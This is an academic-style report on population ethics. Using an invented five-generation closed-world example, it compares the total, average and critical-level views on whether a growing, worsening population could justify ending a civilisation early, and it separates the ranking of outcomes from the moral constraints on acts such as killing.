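# Population ethics of vast future populations: can a large and growing population justify ending a civilisation early?

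## The question, the basic concepts and a worked example

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people ever live, who they are and how well their lives go. Most moral problems concern a fixed set of people. For example, hospital managers dividing a budget among patients know, at least roughly, whose interests are at stake. But when a couple decides whether to have another child, or a government decides whether to pay for contraception, the decision itself helps determine who will exist.

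If each generation of a civilisation is larger than the one before and must live on the same land and materials, the civilisation may come to hold far more people who live far worse lives. This report asks whether that prospect could ever justify ending the civilisation early, and whether it could justify killing people to do so. Philosophers already disagree about the simpler question of whether human survival is worth wanting. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, contrasts Derek Parfit's guarded hope that our descendants might make the future very good with David Benatar's view that it would be better if there were no more people. A civilisation that declines as it grows fits neither view neatly, because life in it may be very good at first and miserable by the end.

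### How the subject arose

Utilitarians hold that acts are right so far as they promote happiness. In *Methods of Ethics* (1874; seventh edition 1907), Henry Sidgwick asked what this implies once human beings can influence their own numbers. He assumed that human life on average contains more pleasure than pain, because nearly everyone treats death as one of the worst evils. Utilitarians should therefore favour population growth if it doesn't lower average happiness. When growth does lower the average, political economists of the school of Malthus, who feared that population would outrun the food supply, often took the best population to be the one with the highest average happiness. Sidgwick argued instead that the population should grow until multiplying "the number of persons living into the amount of average happiness" gives the largest possible product. He admitted that such exactness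 can seem absurd, but replied that even a rough calculation should be as accurate as the case allows.

The economist Francis Edgeworth took up the same problem in 1879 in *The Hedonical Calculus*, which lists population size among the unknowns to solve for in seeking the greatest possible happiness, along with the distribution of means and of labour. Greaves's *Optimum population size* reports that nearly all the economists who later wrote about "optimum population" used the average, but James Meade in 1955 and Partha Dasgupta in 1969 developed Sidgwick's total in economic models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists J. M. E. McTaggart (1927), C. D. Broad (1930) and Jan Narveson (1967) among the philosophers who touched on the problem in the meantime. Arrhenius's *Précis Population Ethics* (2017) suggests that the debate on nuclear power in the 1970s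 made the public aware of how far into the future present actions can have effects, because high-level radioactive waste needs isolation for at least 100,000 years.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) turned these scattered remarks into a field. In one of its central cases, a woman will have a child with a permanent handicap if she conceives now and a child without one if she waits a few months. Most people think that she ought to wait. But waiting does not benefit the child she would have had now, since a different egg and sperm would produce a different child. Population policy raises the same problem. Rapid growth over several generations changes who meets whom and when they have children, so most of the people in the crowded future would never have existed in the uncrowded one, and they cannot complain that growth made them worse off. A natural response is to rank outcomes by the total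 quantity of whatever makes life worth living, no matter who lives it. Parfit found that this leads to what he named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. He looked for a theory that avoids both problems, which he called Theory X, and concluded that he had not found it.

*Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit 2004, first published in 1986) starts from a comparison similar to the one in this report. Some part of the world could have either of two rates of population growth. Under the faster rate, there would later be twice as many people. They would all be worse off, with worse housing, overcrowded schools, more pollution and less unspoilt countryside, but their lives would still be well worth living. Only one of Parfit's two populations will exist. In a civilisation that keeps growing,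 the small rich population exists first, and the choice is whether the large poor one should follow it.

### Which future is better, which acts are permitted, who may decide

Someone who asks whether a civilisation should end early may want to know which of two futures is better, which acts are morally permissible, or who has the right to decide. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same question.

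The question of which future is better is about outcomes. When Parfit asks whether the larger and poorer population would be worse, he means worse in the way that it is worse if more people suffer or die young. An earthquake can make the world worse in this sense even though nobody has done anything wrong. Parfit sets aside the sense of "morally worse" that applies to agents and acts.

Whether a shorter history would be better is a separate question from whether anyone may bring it about. According to Greaves, in *Population axiology*, any plausible moral theory includes some ranking of outcomes, but many theories also include constraints. A constraint is a moral rule, such as the rule against killing, that holds even when breaking it would lead to a better outcome. A person who accepts constraints can therefore agree that a shorter history would be better and still refuse to shorten it.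 Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, makes a related point about antinatalists, who think it is better not to bring new people into existence, even happy ones. To conclude that humanity is obliged to choose extinction, they must also assume that the goodness of outcomes is closely connected to the rightness of the choices that produce them. The ranking still matters to people who accept constraints. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people believe that we have some obligation to make the world better when no constraint forbids it and the sacrifice is not too great, and anyone who believes this needs to know what "better" means when the number of people changes.

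Another basic concept is standing, which concerns whether a particular agent is entitled to carry out an act. A surgeon can be right that an operation would help a patient and that patients may undergo it, but still have no right to operate on someone who has refused. Similarly, a parliament, a dictator and a machine in charge of population policy might all correctly judge which future is best, but it would not follow that each of them may impose it.

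### Lifetime welfare and its zero point

Lifetime welfare is how good a whole life is for the person who lives it, on a scale where zero marks a life neither good nor bad for that person. A wretched life may greatly benefit others and still have negative lifetime welfare, because benefits to others don't count towards it. Since the measure covers the whole life, a life with terrible years can still be well above zero.

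The zero point matters when populations differ in size. Two people at welfare level 10 have a total of 20, and five people at level 5 have a total of 25, so the second group has more welfare. But if the scale reads 3 points too high, the true levels are 7 and 2, the totals are 14 and 10, and the first group has more. If the two groups were the same size, shifting every level by the same amount could not change which total is larger.

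It is hard to say what makes a life neutral. In *Better than nothing*, Brown (2023) finds that each of the usual definitions suits some theories of well-being and clashes with others. On one definition, a life is good if it is better for the person than not existing, but Brown and several other philosophers think that this comparison is meaningless. On another, a life is good if it contains more good than bad. This causes trouble for anyone who thinks that pain weighs more heavily than pleasure. Suppose the value of a life is its pleasure minus twice its pain. A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain then scores minus 4, and a life with 1 unit of pleasure and 2 of pain scores minus 3. If "more pleasure than pain" made a life good, the first life would be good and the second bad, even though the first has the lower score.

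Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, use a simpler benchmark, on which a neutral life is as good as a life with no experiences, such as one spent in a permanent coma. Brown objects less to this definition, though it will not suit anyone who believes that a life without any pleasure is already bad. He also considers definitions based on how the value of a life rises and falls over time, and shows that they work only if one rules out certain theories of well-being in advance. He grants that these problems are not decisive reasons to reject a definition. They do mean that a claim about lives near zero depends partly on a prior view of what makes a life go well.

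Surveys of the public have not produced an agreed figure either. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight survey estimates of the neutral point, where well-being turns from negative to positive on a 0-to-10 scale. They range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82, and much of the spread comes from the wording. In one British pilot study, people asked when life is no longer worth living put the neutral point at 1.26, while those asked where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance put it at 5.30. Such differences matter in practice, because thirty more years at 7 out of 10 are worth 60 points if the neutral point is 5 and 150 points if it is 2. These surveys concern how well life is going at a given time, so their numbers can't be applied to lifetime welfare, but there is little reason to expect that whole lives would be easier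 to place.

### Everyone who ever lives, or everyone alive now

A population axiology ranks outcomes as better or worse when they differ in who exists and how many. Each outcome is a complete history of the world, including the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Sidgwick's phrase about "persons living" can suggest considering only the people alive at a given moment, but a population that looks best in its own century may use up what later centuries need. Greaves, writing on optimum population, distinguishes momentary from timeless states of affairs and holds that our practical interest must ultimately be in the timeless kind.

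The difference is starkest when someone dies early. Imagine three people whose lives are on course for lifetime welfare of 90, 60 and 30. Killing the third person would raise the average among those now alive from 60 to 75. It would lower the average among everyone who ever lives, because the third person still counts and an early death reduces their lifetime welfare. If it fell from 30 to 20, that average would drop from 60 to just under 57. Blackorby and colleagues similarly argue that welfare figures must cover whole lives, since figures for single periods lead to counter-intuitive recommendations about ending lives. A mediocre year may fall short of whatever standard one sets for creating a new person, but it does not follow that the person living through it would be better off dead.

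Counting whole histories removes this bad argument for killing, but others remain. A death can also prevent descendants from being born, and if they would have had bad lives, the benefit of preventing those lives has to be weighed against the loss to the person who dies.

### Four ways growth can stop

"Ending a civilisation early" sounds like the name of a single act, but it covers very different courses of events.

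People may choose to have fewer children, as is already happening in much of the world. According to figures Greaves cites, women in the more developed regions were by 2015 on course to have about 0.8 daughters each, after allowing for mortality. A population needs 1 daughter per woman to stay constant in the long run. A civilisation that stayed below that rate for long enough would end without anyone having imposed it.

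Alternatively, an authority may prevent births that people would otherwise have chosen. There is no sharp border between such prevention and free choice. Greaves describes a continuum between coercion and mild incentives, and notes that some policies, such as contraceptive services, only make it easier to have fewer children. A tax on third children lies somewhere along that continuum, and forced sterilisation lies at the coercive end.

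Growth can also stop because some people let others die when they could have saved them. For example, people with stored food may refuse to share it during a shortage, or a government may close its hospitals to some group and leave sick members untreated. Finally, growth can stop because some people kill others.

Any of the four can leave a world in which no further generation appears, so a sentence such as "it would be better if this civilisation ended early" is easy to misunderstand. A speaker may mean that no more children are born, while a listener may take the sentence as a case for massacre. Growth can also stop without the civilisation ending, if the population levels off and stays there.

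A ranking of outcomes distinguishes some of these cases. Greaves expects every plausible population axiology to prefer fewer births to more deaths, with the suffering that famine or war involves, when either would hold the population to the same size. People who die early lose part of a life they were living, but whether people who are never conceived lose anything is disputed, and Blackorby and colleagues deny that they do. The ranking is less help in distinguishing free choice from compulsion. If a voluntary and a forced fall in births left everyone who ever lives with exactly the same lifetime welfare, an axiology concerned only with welfare would rate the two histories equally good. The wrong of compulsion in that case has to come from the ethics of acts or from the question of standing. Any moral difference between preventing births and killing people, beyond the difference in outcomes,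 also needs a separate argument.

### The closed-world example

In this invented example, a civilisation lives in a closed world with fixed resources. It lasts five generations and then ends, whatever anyone does. Each generation has twice as many people as the one before.

| Generation | People (billions) | Lifetime welfare per person | Welfare total of the generation (billions) | People who have ever lived (billions) |
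|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80 | 800 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 800 | 70 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 | 400 | 150 |
| 5 | 160 | −1 | −160 | 310 |

The example assumes that everyone within a generation is equally well off and that the figures for earlier generations stay the same whenever the civilisation ends. It also assumes that later generations take nothing from earlier ones and that nobody suffers from belonging to the last generation. The last assumption is optimistic, since in reality that generation would have no younger people to look after them in old age.

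If every generation shares the same quantity of resources equally, each person's share halves from one generation to the next. In the fixed-resources model that Greaves describes, a larger share always makes a life better, each extra unit adds less than the one before, and life becomes worse than neutral below some level of consumption. The invented welfare figures are round numbers and match this model except at the bottom. If the share in generation 5 is one unit, going from four units to two lowers a person's welfare by 15 points, or 7.5 per unit, but going from two units to one lowers it by only 6. In the model, the second drop would be at least 7.5 points. This mismatch doesn't affect any argument about where to stop.

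The totals depend heavily on the zero point. More than half of all the people who ever live in this civilisation belong to generation 5, and their lives are one point below neutral. If the true zero were 2 points lower, the total for generation 5 would change from minus 160 billion to plus 160 billion. If it were 6 points higher, the total for generation 4 would fall from 400 billion to minus 80 billion. The example stipulates where zero lies, but no one can do this for an actual population.

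The table also applies to only some of the ways the civilisation could end. If it ends after generation 3 because the members of that generation have no children, by choice or otherwise, and ending this way doesn't make their lives worse, then 70 billion people have lived, at the levels shown. If the members of generation 3 instead die young, by neglect or by violence, the same 70 billion have lived, but the figure of 20 is no longer right for the last 40 billion of them. If the killing begins once generation 4 is alive, 150 billion people have lived, rather than 70 billion.

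After which generation would it be best to stop? At each point, the choice is whether to add the next generation to a history that already contains the earlier ones. Generation 2 has the largest welfare total, but that doesn't settle the question, because nobody is choosing one generation in place of another. Generation 4 is perhaps the most instructive case. Each of its 80 billion people has a life that is slightly good for them but far worse than any life in the first generation, and much of the disagreement in population ethics is about whether a history is better or worse for containing such people.

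## The total view: more lives worth living make a better future

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of lifetime welfare. A new person with a lifetime welfare of 5 adds 5 to the value of the world, and one with a lifetime welfare of −1 subtracts 1.

### Why every life should count

Sidgwick held this view, but according to *Utilitarianism* (2026), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, he asserted it in an authoritative tone without really arguing for it. Later philosophers have supplied arguments.

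One argument for the total view starts from the problems with giving new lives no weight. In 1973 Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Policymakers often behave as if he were right. According to an article in The Economist, Britain's clinical guidelines on infertility treatment focus on the benefits to the mother and exclude the value of the child. The article also describes William MacAskill's case of a woman with a temporary vitamin deficiency. If she conceives now, her child will suffer headaches later in life, and if she waits, she will have a different child who will not. If creating either child is as good as creating none, the two choices are equally good and she has no reason to wait. John Broome tried hard to preserve Narveson's neutrality in *Weighing Lives* (2004) before he "grudgingly concluded" that he had to abandon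 it. On the total view, the woman should wait because the second child's life would contain more welfare.

The other main argument is that the value of a choice should not depend on the lives of people it cannot affect. Suppose historians in generation 3 of the closed world find that generation 1 had a lifetime welfare of 40, rather than 80. It would be odd if this affected whether generation 4 should exist, since everyone in generation 1 is dead and nothing can help or harm them now. The same goes for people on a planet too distant to reach. On the total view, generation 4 adds 80 billion lives at 5 points each, or 400 billion points, however well or badly anyone else has lived.

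All additive views share this independence, because on them each life adds its own amount of value, whatever other lives exist. On the total view, the line between lives that improve the world and lives that make it worse is at zero, the point where a life stops being good for the person who lives it. If someone is glad to be alive, with good reason, and their existence makes nobody else worse off, it is hard to say whose interests could make their existence bad. A philosopher who draws the line higher needs a reason that does not come from the interests of anyone in the outcome.

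### Why early extinction would be an enormous loss

When people die young, the world also loses the descendants they would have had. According to The Economist, W. Brian Arthur calculated in 1981 that society loses 32 potential children for every 100 people who die on the road, but 2 for every 100 who die of cancer, because road victims tend to be younger. Road safety budgets don't normally count these potential children. On the total view they should, and extinction would mean the loss of everyone's future descendants.

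In *Who Cares?*, Tännsjö (2021) quotes a comparison by Parfit that shows how large this loss could be. Parfit imagines peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, although most people think the reverse. His reason was that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If 10 billion people were born in each century of that billion years, there would be 100 million billion of them. Even if each had a lifetime welfare of only 1, their total welfare would be 125,000 times that of generation 1 in the closed world.

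Georg Henrik von Wright, a Finnish philosopher, once argued against Tännsjö that extinction is a trifling matter. Humanity will have a last generation whatever anyone does, he said, so what matters is that it ends happily, and afterwards nobody will be left to complain. In the closed world, this reasoning favours stopping after generation 1, when everyone has a welfare of 80. Tännsjö replies that a morality concerned only with actual people would also allow someone to create a population with lives just worth living instead of an equally large one with terrific lives. His reply shows that the welfare of possible people matters when somebody is going to exist. A defender of the happy ending can accept this and still deny that it is better that somebody exists than that nobody does, so the total view also needs the premise that a good life is worth adding.

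The argument also needs the future to be good. Toby Ord, who writes on existential risk, stresses the potential that humanity would lose by dying out. Tännsjö objects that what counts is what would have happened had humanity survived, not what could have. He thinks that most human lives contain a little more happiness than unhappiness, because moderately happy creatures want to go on living, which helps them survive. He considers the objection that a false belief in the value of one's life would help just as much, and answers that evolution generally favours reliable ways of forming beliefs. This evolutionary argument is admittedly speculative. Even if it holds for the conditions in which humans evolved, it gives little assurance about a crowded world where people have a small fraction of the resources their ancestors had. It also leaves out other animals. Mogensen notes that people concerned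 about what humans do to animals are especially likely to doubt that human extinction would be bad, and cites a 2018 argument by the philosopher Todd May about the torment humans cause animals. Someone who adds animal welfare to the total could find that a long human future lowers it.

### Where the total view stops growth

In the closed world, the totals after generations 1 to 5 are 800, 1,800, 2,600, 3,000 and 2,840 billion. Generations 3 and 4 add 1,200 billion between them, but generation 5 subtracts 160 billion, so on the total view growth should stop after generation 4. By then, lifetime welfare has fallen from 80 to 5.

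Stopping there is the best of the five endings, but a civilisation that could also control its growth could do better. Suppose any generation of 20 billion people would have a welfare of 50, as generation 2 does. If the population grew to 20 billion and stayed there through generation 5, the total would be 4,800 billion, well above 3,000 billion. When resources are fixed, the total view can therefore favour a smaller population that lasts longer over one that doubles until life is barely worth living.

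On the total view, ending a civilisation early is better only if the lives that would otherwise follow are bad on balance, after allowing for any effects on people already alive. Large numbers alone are never a reason to end it. The 160 billion people of generation 5 are a reason to stop because their lives are slightly bad. If their welfare were 1 instead of −1, they would be an equally strong reason to continue. One bad generation is not always enough to justify stopping. If the civilisation could survive beyond generation 5, and generation 6 would have 160 billion people at a welfare of 3, the two generations together would add 320 billion to total welfare, so it would be better to go through the bad period than to stop before it.

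Critics raise a separate objection about acts, called the replacement argument. They argue that maximising welfare permits killing people if others at least as well off take their place.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

If enough extra people can make up for any fall in the quality of life, the total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which many philosophers cannot accept. Parfit's formulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that for any population of ten billion or more people with excellent lives, we can imagine a larger population that would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are only just worth living. Parfit pictured those lives as little more than "muzak and potatoes".

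Ten billion people at welfare level 80 have a total welfare of 800 billion. More than 800 billion people at level 1 would have a larger total, as would more than 80 trillion people at level 0.01. At any positive level, however low, a large enough population would have a larger total.

The Repugnant Conclusion can arise without an impossibly crowded planet, because the people in the larger population need not all be alive at once. The Economist imagines a world so close to environmental ruin that each generation can extend the species' lifespan by one generation if it lives less well, and asks, "Where do you stop?" If the choice is between one last generation of ten billion people with a welfare of 80 and a series of generations of ten billion people with a welfare of 1, the series has the greater total once it reaches 81 generations. At 25 years per generation, that takes only about two thousand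 years.

### The mere addition paradox

Giving up the total view is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. In Parfit's mere addition paradox, the same conclusion follows from premises that don't mention totals. The paradox compares three populations, here with invented figures.

| Population | People and lifetime welfare | Total (billions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 80 | 800 | 80 |
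| A+ | 10 billion at 80 and 10 billion at 40 | 1,200 | 60 |
| B | 20 billion at 65 | 1,300 | 65 |

A+ contains everyone in A, just as well off as before, and another ten billion people whose lives are worse but still well worth living. The two groups have no contact, so neither exploits the other. The addition premise is that A+ is no worse than A. It seems true, since nobody has lost anything and the extra people have good lives.

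B has as many people as A+, its total and average wellbeing are higher, and everyone in it is equally well off. It therefore seems that B is better than A+, a claim called the levelling premise.

The paradox also depends on transitivity, the principle that if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. If A were better than B, it would also be better than A+, because B is better than A+. That contradicts the addition premise, so A is not better than B, even though B's members are all worse off than A's. If A+ is at least as good as A, and not merely no worse, then B is better than A.

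Repeating the reasoning leads to ever larger populations with ever lower welfare, but a single round can lead to the same result. Adding 990 billion people at 1 to population A lowers the average to 1.79. A population of the same size, 1,000 billion, with everyone at 2 has a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality, so by the levelling premise it is better. But ten billion people have fallen from 80 to 2 so that each of the others could gain one point. Over many rounds, each loss is small enough to seem reasonable. The single round shows how large a loss the levelling premise can count as an improvement overall.

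Critics disagree about which premise to reject. Supporters of the average view reject the addition premise because the extra people lower the average. Supporters of a critical level also reject it when the extra people's welfare falls below that level. Both must then explain how adding people who are glad to be alive, without making anyone else worse off, can make things worse. Others reject the levelling premise, at least once the changes become large. In his paper on overpopulation, Parfit suggested that losing the best things in life could make things worse even when it brings a great net gain in welfare. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels reject transitivity. This lets them accept each separate comparison, but someone choosing among all three populations may find that each is worse than one of the others.

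The addition premise is the most important one for deciding when to end a civilisation. In the closed world, generation 4 lives after the others and takes nothing from them, so adding it is mere addition. A philosopher can therefore reject the Repugnant Conclusion, by denying the levelling premise or transitivity, and still hold that the longer history is no worse than the shorter one. Only someone who rejects the addition premise has a reason here to stop while lives are still worth living. The case is different if survival requires earlier generations to make sacrifices, as in The Economist's example, because some people then lose so that others can exist.

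### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, enough lives barely worth living can make up for terrible ones. According to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, there is a better population that contains all the terrible lives and many more lives barely worth living. If ten billion people have excellent lives at 80, their total is 800 billion. A second population has ten billion people at −80, whose lives are full of suffering, and everyone else in it is at 1. The second population has the higher total if more than 1,600 billion people are at 1.

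This affects the rule about when to stop, because "bad on balance" describes a sum, and a sum can be positive while billions of people suffer terribly. The example assumes that all 80 billion people of generation 4 are at 5. If 70 billion were at 20 and 10 billion at −100 instead, the total would still be 400 billion, and the total view would still favour bringing that generation into existence. Many people who can accept the Repugnant Conclusion find this harder to accept, because the sufferers gain nothing from the others' existence.

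### Accepting the conclusion

Tännsjö accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and denies that it is repugnant. He asks readers to compare a future in which humanity ends happily, with ten billion happy people, to one in which it continues indefinitely with lives just worth living. His intuition is that humanity should continue, even if average happiness falls, as long as total happiness increases. He also thinks ordinary lives are only moderately happy, so he sees a smaller gap between such a future and the present than most of his critics do.

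Other defenders try to explain why the conclusion seems worse than it is. People have poor intuitions about very large numbers and about how small amounts add up. They may imagine belonging to one of the populations and prefer the one where they would be better off. They may also take "barely worth living" to mean a bad life, though such a life is by definition good for the person living it.

These explanations have some force, but critics can change the examples. The 81 generations in the series above have ten billion members each, only a little more than the present population of the world, and some people will still prefer the single excellent generation. Pointing out that barely good lives are good also doesn't justify the terrible lives in the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Tännsjö's comparison involves humanity's survival, which many people want because they value its projects and traditions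 or simply dread its extinction. We can test for this by imagining that everyone in the long future lives at the same time on many planets, which makes no difference on the total view. If the larger population then seems less attractive, the original intuition was partly about survival and gives less support to adding up welfare.

Tännsjö's practical proposals also show how much a totalist may ask of people to prolong history. He would accept a global despotism if nothing else could prevent extinction through climate change. In a worse case, he imagines the last habitable country shutting out refugees because everyone would die if it let them in, and concludes that on some total view this would be permissible. As long as future lives would be good on balance, a totalist would be more tempted to let people die to keep a civilisation going than to end it, although the second is the more familiar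 worry about overpopulation.

### Whether rival views avoid repugnance

People often reject the total view because other theories avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, reply that most of these theories avoid only Parfit's version, which compares two populations and assumes no one else ever exists. Actual choices add people to an existing population, which includes at least everyone who has died.

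Suppose that 100 billion people have already lived at −10, and we must choose between adding ten billion excellent lives at 80 and adding 1,000 billion barely good lives at 1. The excellent lives would bring the overall average to about −1.8, and the barely good lives would bring it to exactly 0, so the average view favours the barely good lives. It would even favour adding 1,000 billion lives at 0 over the excellent lives, since that would bring the average to about −0.9. The total view also favours the barely good lives over the excellent ones, but it doesn't favour the lives at 0, because they add nothing to the sum.

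Budolfson and Spears prove that a large family of theories, including the total and average views, implies both the Repugnant and the Very Repugnant Conclusion for some existing population. Their central assumption is that as more people are added at a given level of wellbeing, the population's overall level, as the theory measures it, approaches that level. A theory that violates this assumption lets a tiny fraction of people matter more than nearly everyone else. Some theories do violate it, for example by ranking certain higher goods above any amount of lower ones. Budolfson and Spears answer that such a theory can favour giving one person an extra minute of opera even if everyone else goes from a comfortable life to one of constant, severe intestinal pain.

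Their proof shows that each of these theories has repugnant implications in some cases, but not that they all have them in the same cases. On the average view, a case like the one above can arise only if the existing population's average is below the level of the barely good lives. The closed world begins with ten billion people at 80, so the proof does not show that the average view favours adding generation 4. Critics can still choose the theory whose worst implications are least bad.

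The Center for Reducing Suffering takes this second course in a reply to Budolfson and Spears, defending minimalist views, on which good things never offset independent bad ones. These views avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion because barely good lives, however many, cannot make up for terrible ones. The Center also argues that any comparable conclusions these views face are less repugnant. But if happiness cannot offset suffering, excellent future lives give no independent reason for a civilisation to continue.

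Budolfson and Spears also argue that the average and total views disagree less in practice than philosophers suppose, because they expect future people to be better off than past people. If 100 billion people have already lived at a welfare level of 10, adding 20 billion people at 45 gives an overall average of about 15.8, while adding ten billion at 50 gives about 13.6. Even the average view therefore prefers the larger future, although each person in it is somewhat worse off. In the closed world, every generation is worse off than the one before, so this source of agreement disappears.

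### The joint statement of 2021

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) set out a position shared by 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers, including Tännsjö, Broome, Greaves, Budolfson and Spears. Their main claim is that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They add that the conclusion follows from many plausible principles, but that this is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. They also say that a theory's other properties matter and may prove decisive. They neither endorse nor oppose the total view or the conclusion itself.

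The signatories agree on this for different reasons, and some reject arguments that others rely on. Some distrust intuitions about huge numbers. Some think the impossibility theorems proved by Arrhenius and others are strong arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion. Others think "a life worth living" may be too unclear for the conclusion to be well defined. Others think a theory concerned with benefits to particular people can accept the large population if its members could not have had better lives. Zuber and colleagues also note that Parfit, in a 2017 paper, called his own earlier reasoning a "mistake", because one cannot reject strong arguments merely by finding their conclusions implausible.

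A critic can answer that the number of signatories is not an argument, and that 29 like-minded researchers are not a survey of the field. If the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion is sound, it counts against the total view, though perhaps not decisively. The statement takes no position on whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable.

The signatories also argue that a theory with repugnant implications in principle need not give repugnant recommendations in practice, since the enormous populations involved may never be possible. This is a fair point about most public policy, but it is of limited help in deciding when a civilisation should end, because a civilisation that might last millions of years could face a real choice between a short history of excellent lives and a long one of barely good lives.

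## Average and critical-level views: how a cutoff on quality is justified

The average view and critical-level views reject the addition premise, so they can favour stopping the closed world while its people still have lives worth living. On the average view, a new life improves a history only if it is better than the average of all the other lives. On a critical-level view, the new life must exceed a fixed standard.

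### The average view

On the average view, one outcome is better than another if lifetime welfare per person who ever lives is greater. If n people ever live, with lifetime welfare w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ, the value of the outcome is:

V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

In the closed world, the averages after generations 1 to 5 are 80, 60, 37.1, 20 and 9.2. On the average view, growth should therefore stop after generation 1, even though the 20 billion people of generation 2 would have had good lives at 50.

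The average view is attractive because numbers can never make up for a fall in quality. A population at welfare level 1 has an average of 1, however large it is, so it can never outrank a population at 80. Unlike the total view, the average view also works without a zero point. If every figure in the closed world were 6 points too high, correcting them would lower all five averages by 6 and leave their order unchanged. This is an advantage because philosophers and survey respondents disagree about which welfare level is neutral.

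In another argument, a self-interested person chooses a history to be born into, with an equal chance of being anyone in it. They would prefer generation 1 alone, with an expected welfare of 80, to the full five generations, with an expected welfare of 9.2. But this supports the average view only if we assume that the chooser is certain to exist in either history. If they instead had an equal chance of being any of the 310 billion people who might live, and not existing counted as 0, generation 1 alone would offer an expected welfare of only 2.6, and they would prefer the full history.

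The average view also gives no weight to the number of people, even when their quality of life is high. It ranks a history containing one person at 81 above one containing ten billion people at 80. Whether it favours adding new lives also depends on how good the other lives in the history are. If generation 1 had been at 40, adding generation 2 at 50 would have raised the average to 46.7, and growth should have continued for one more generation, even though the lives in generation 2 would have been the same.

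*The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001) illustrates this dependence with a family. A parent can spend some resources on a disabled child, which gives the parent a lifetime welfare of 6 and the child 5. Or the parent can have a second child and spend the resources on that one, which gives the parent 6, the first child 0 and the second 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead. If Euclid's lifetime welfare was 4, the average is 5 with one child and 4 with two, so having one child is better on the average view. If it was −10, the average is one third with one child and one half with two, so having two is better. It is hard to believe that the parent needs to know how well Euclid's life went to make this choice.

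Averaging only over people alive now would leave Euclid out, but killing anyone below the average would then seem to be an improvement, because the dead would no longer count. If the average instead covered everyone who has ever lived, it would fall from 20 to 18.4 if the members of generation 4 died halfway through their lives, with a lifetime welfare of 2 instead of 5. Supporters of the average view therefore have to count the dead and accept that Euclid's welfare can affect whether a parent today should have another child.

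The average view does worst when the average is negative. If two people are at 6 and −14, their average is −4, and adding someone at −2 raises it. The view counts this as an improvement, although the new person has a bad life and nobody else gains. In *Population ethics with thresholds*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) call such implications unacceptable and report that population ethicists almost universally reject averaging.

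### Critical levels

Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, proposed a family of views that keep the standard for new lives fixed. Their critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a constant c, the critical level, from each person's lifetime welfare and adds up the results:

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c) = n × (average welfare − c)

Adding a person makes the outcome better if their welfare is above c and worse if it is below. If c is 0, this is the total view. The table compares the views in the closed world, with totals and values in billions.

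| Last generation | Average | Total | Value at critical level 10 | Value at critical level 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 800 | 700 | 550 |
| 2 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,500 | 1,050 |
| 3 | 37.1 | 2,600 | 1,900 | 850 |
| 4 | 20 | 3,000 | 1,500 | −750 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 2,840 | −260 | −4,910 |

If the critical level is between 5 and 20 (10, for example), growth should stop after generation 3. If it is between 20 and 50 (25, for example), growth should stop after generation 2. Above 50, growth should stop after generation 1, as on the average view.

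Large numbers alone can be a reason to end a civilisation on a critical-level view, even if everyone is glad to be alive, but never on the total view. At a critical level of 10, the 80 billion people of generation 4 subtract 400 billion, and twice as many would subtract 800 billion. At a critical level of 25, the history that ends after generation 4 has a negative value. If an empty world has a value of 0, it would have been better for none of these 150 billion people to have lived, although all of them had lives worth living.

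As on the total view, later, better generations can make up for a poor one. If generation 5 had 160 billion people at welfare level 15, it would add 800 billion at a critical level of 10, twice what generation 4 subtracts, so the civilisation should continue through both.

The strongest argument for critical-level views, which also supports the total view, is that a choice should not depend on people it cannot affect. Under this principle, which Blackorby and colleagues call existence independence, the ranking of two outcomes should not depend on whether some further people exist who would be equally well off in both. The principle is also practical, because nobody knows how many people lived in the distant past or how happy they were.

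Existence independence implies that the critical level is the same for every population. Suppose that adding a person at welfare level 10 to some population leaves its value unchanged. The original members are equally well off either way, so the comparison cannot depend on them. Adding a person at level 10 to any other population must therefore also leave its value unchanged. Together with a few basic assumptions, such as that an outcome is better if someone is better off and nobody is worse off, existence independence allows only critical-level views and variants that give extra weight to the worse off. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert, 1995) derives critical-level principles from a similar condition about the welfare of the dead.

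The total view also satisfies existence independence, so this argument does not show that the critical level should be above zero. A positive level follows only if we also require that a theory avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. At a critical level of 10, a population whose members each have a welfare of 1 has negative value, and adding more such people lowers that value further. Anyone willing to accept the Repugnant Conclusion can therefore accept the argument from independence and remain a totalist.

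### Creating a life and continuing one

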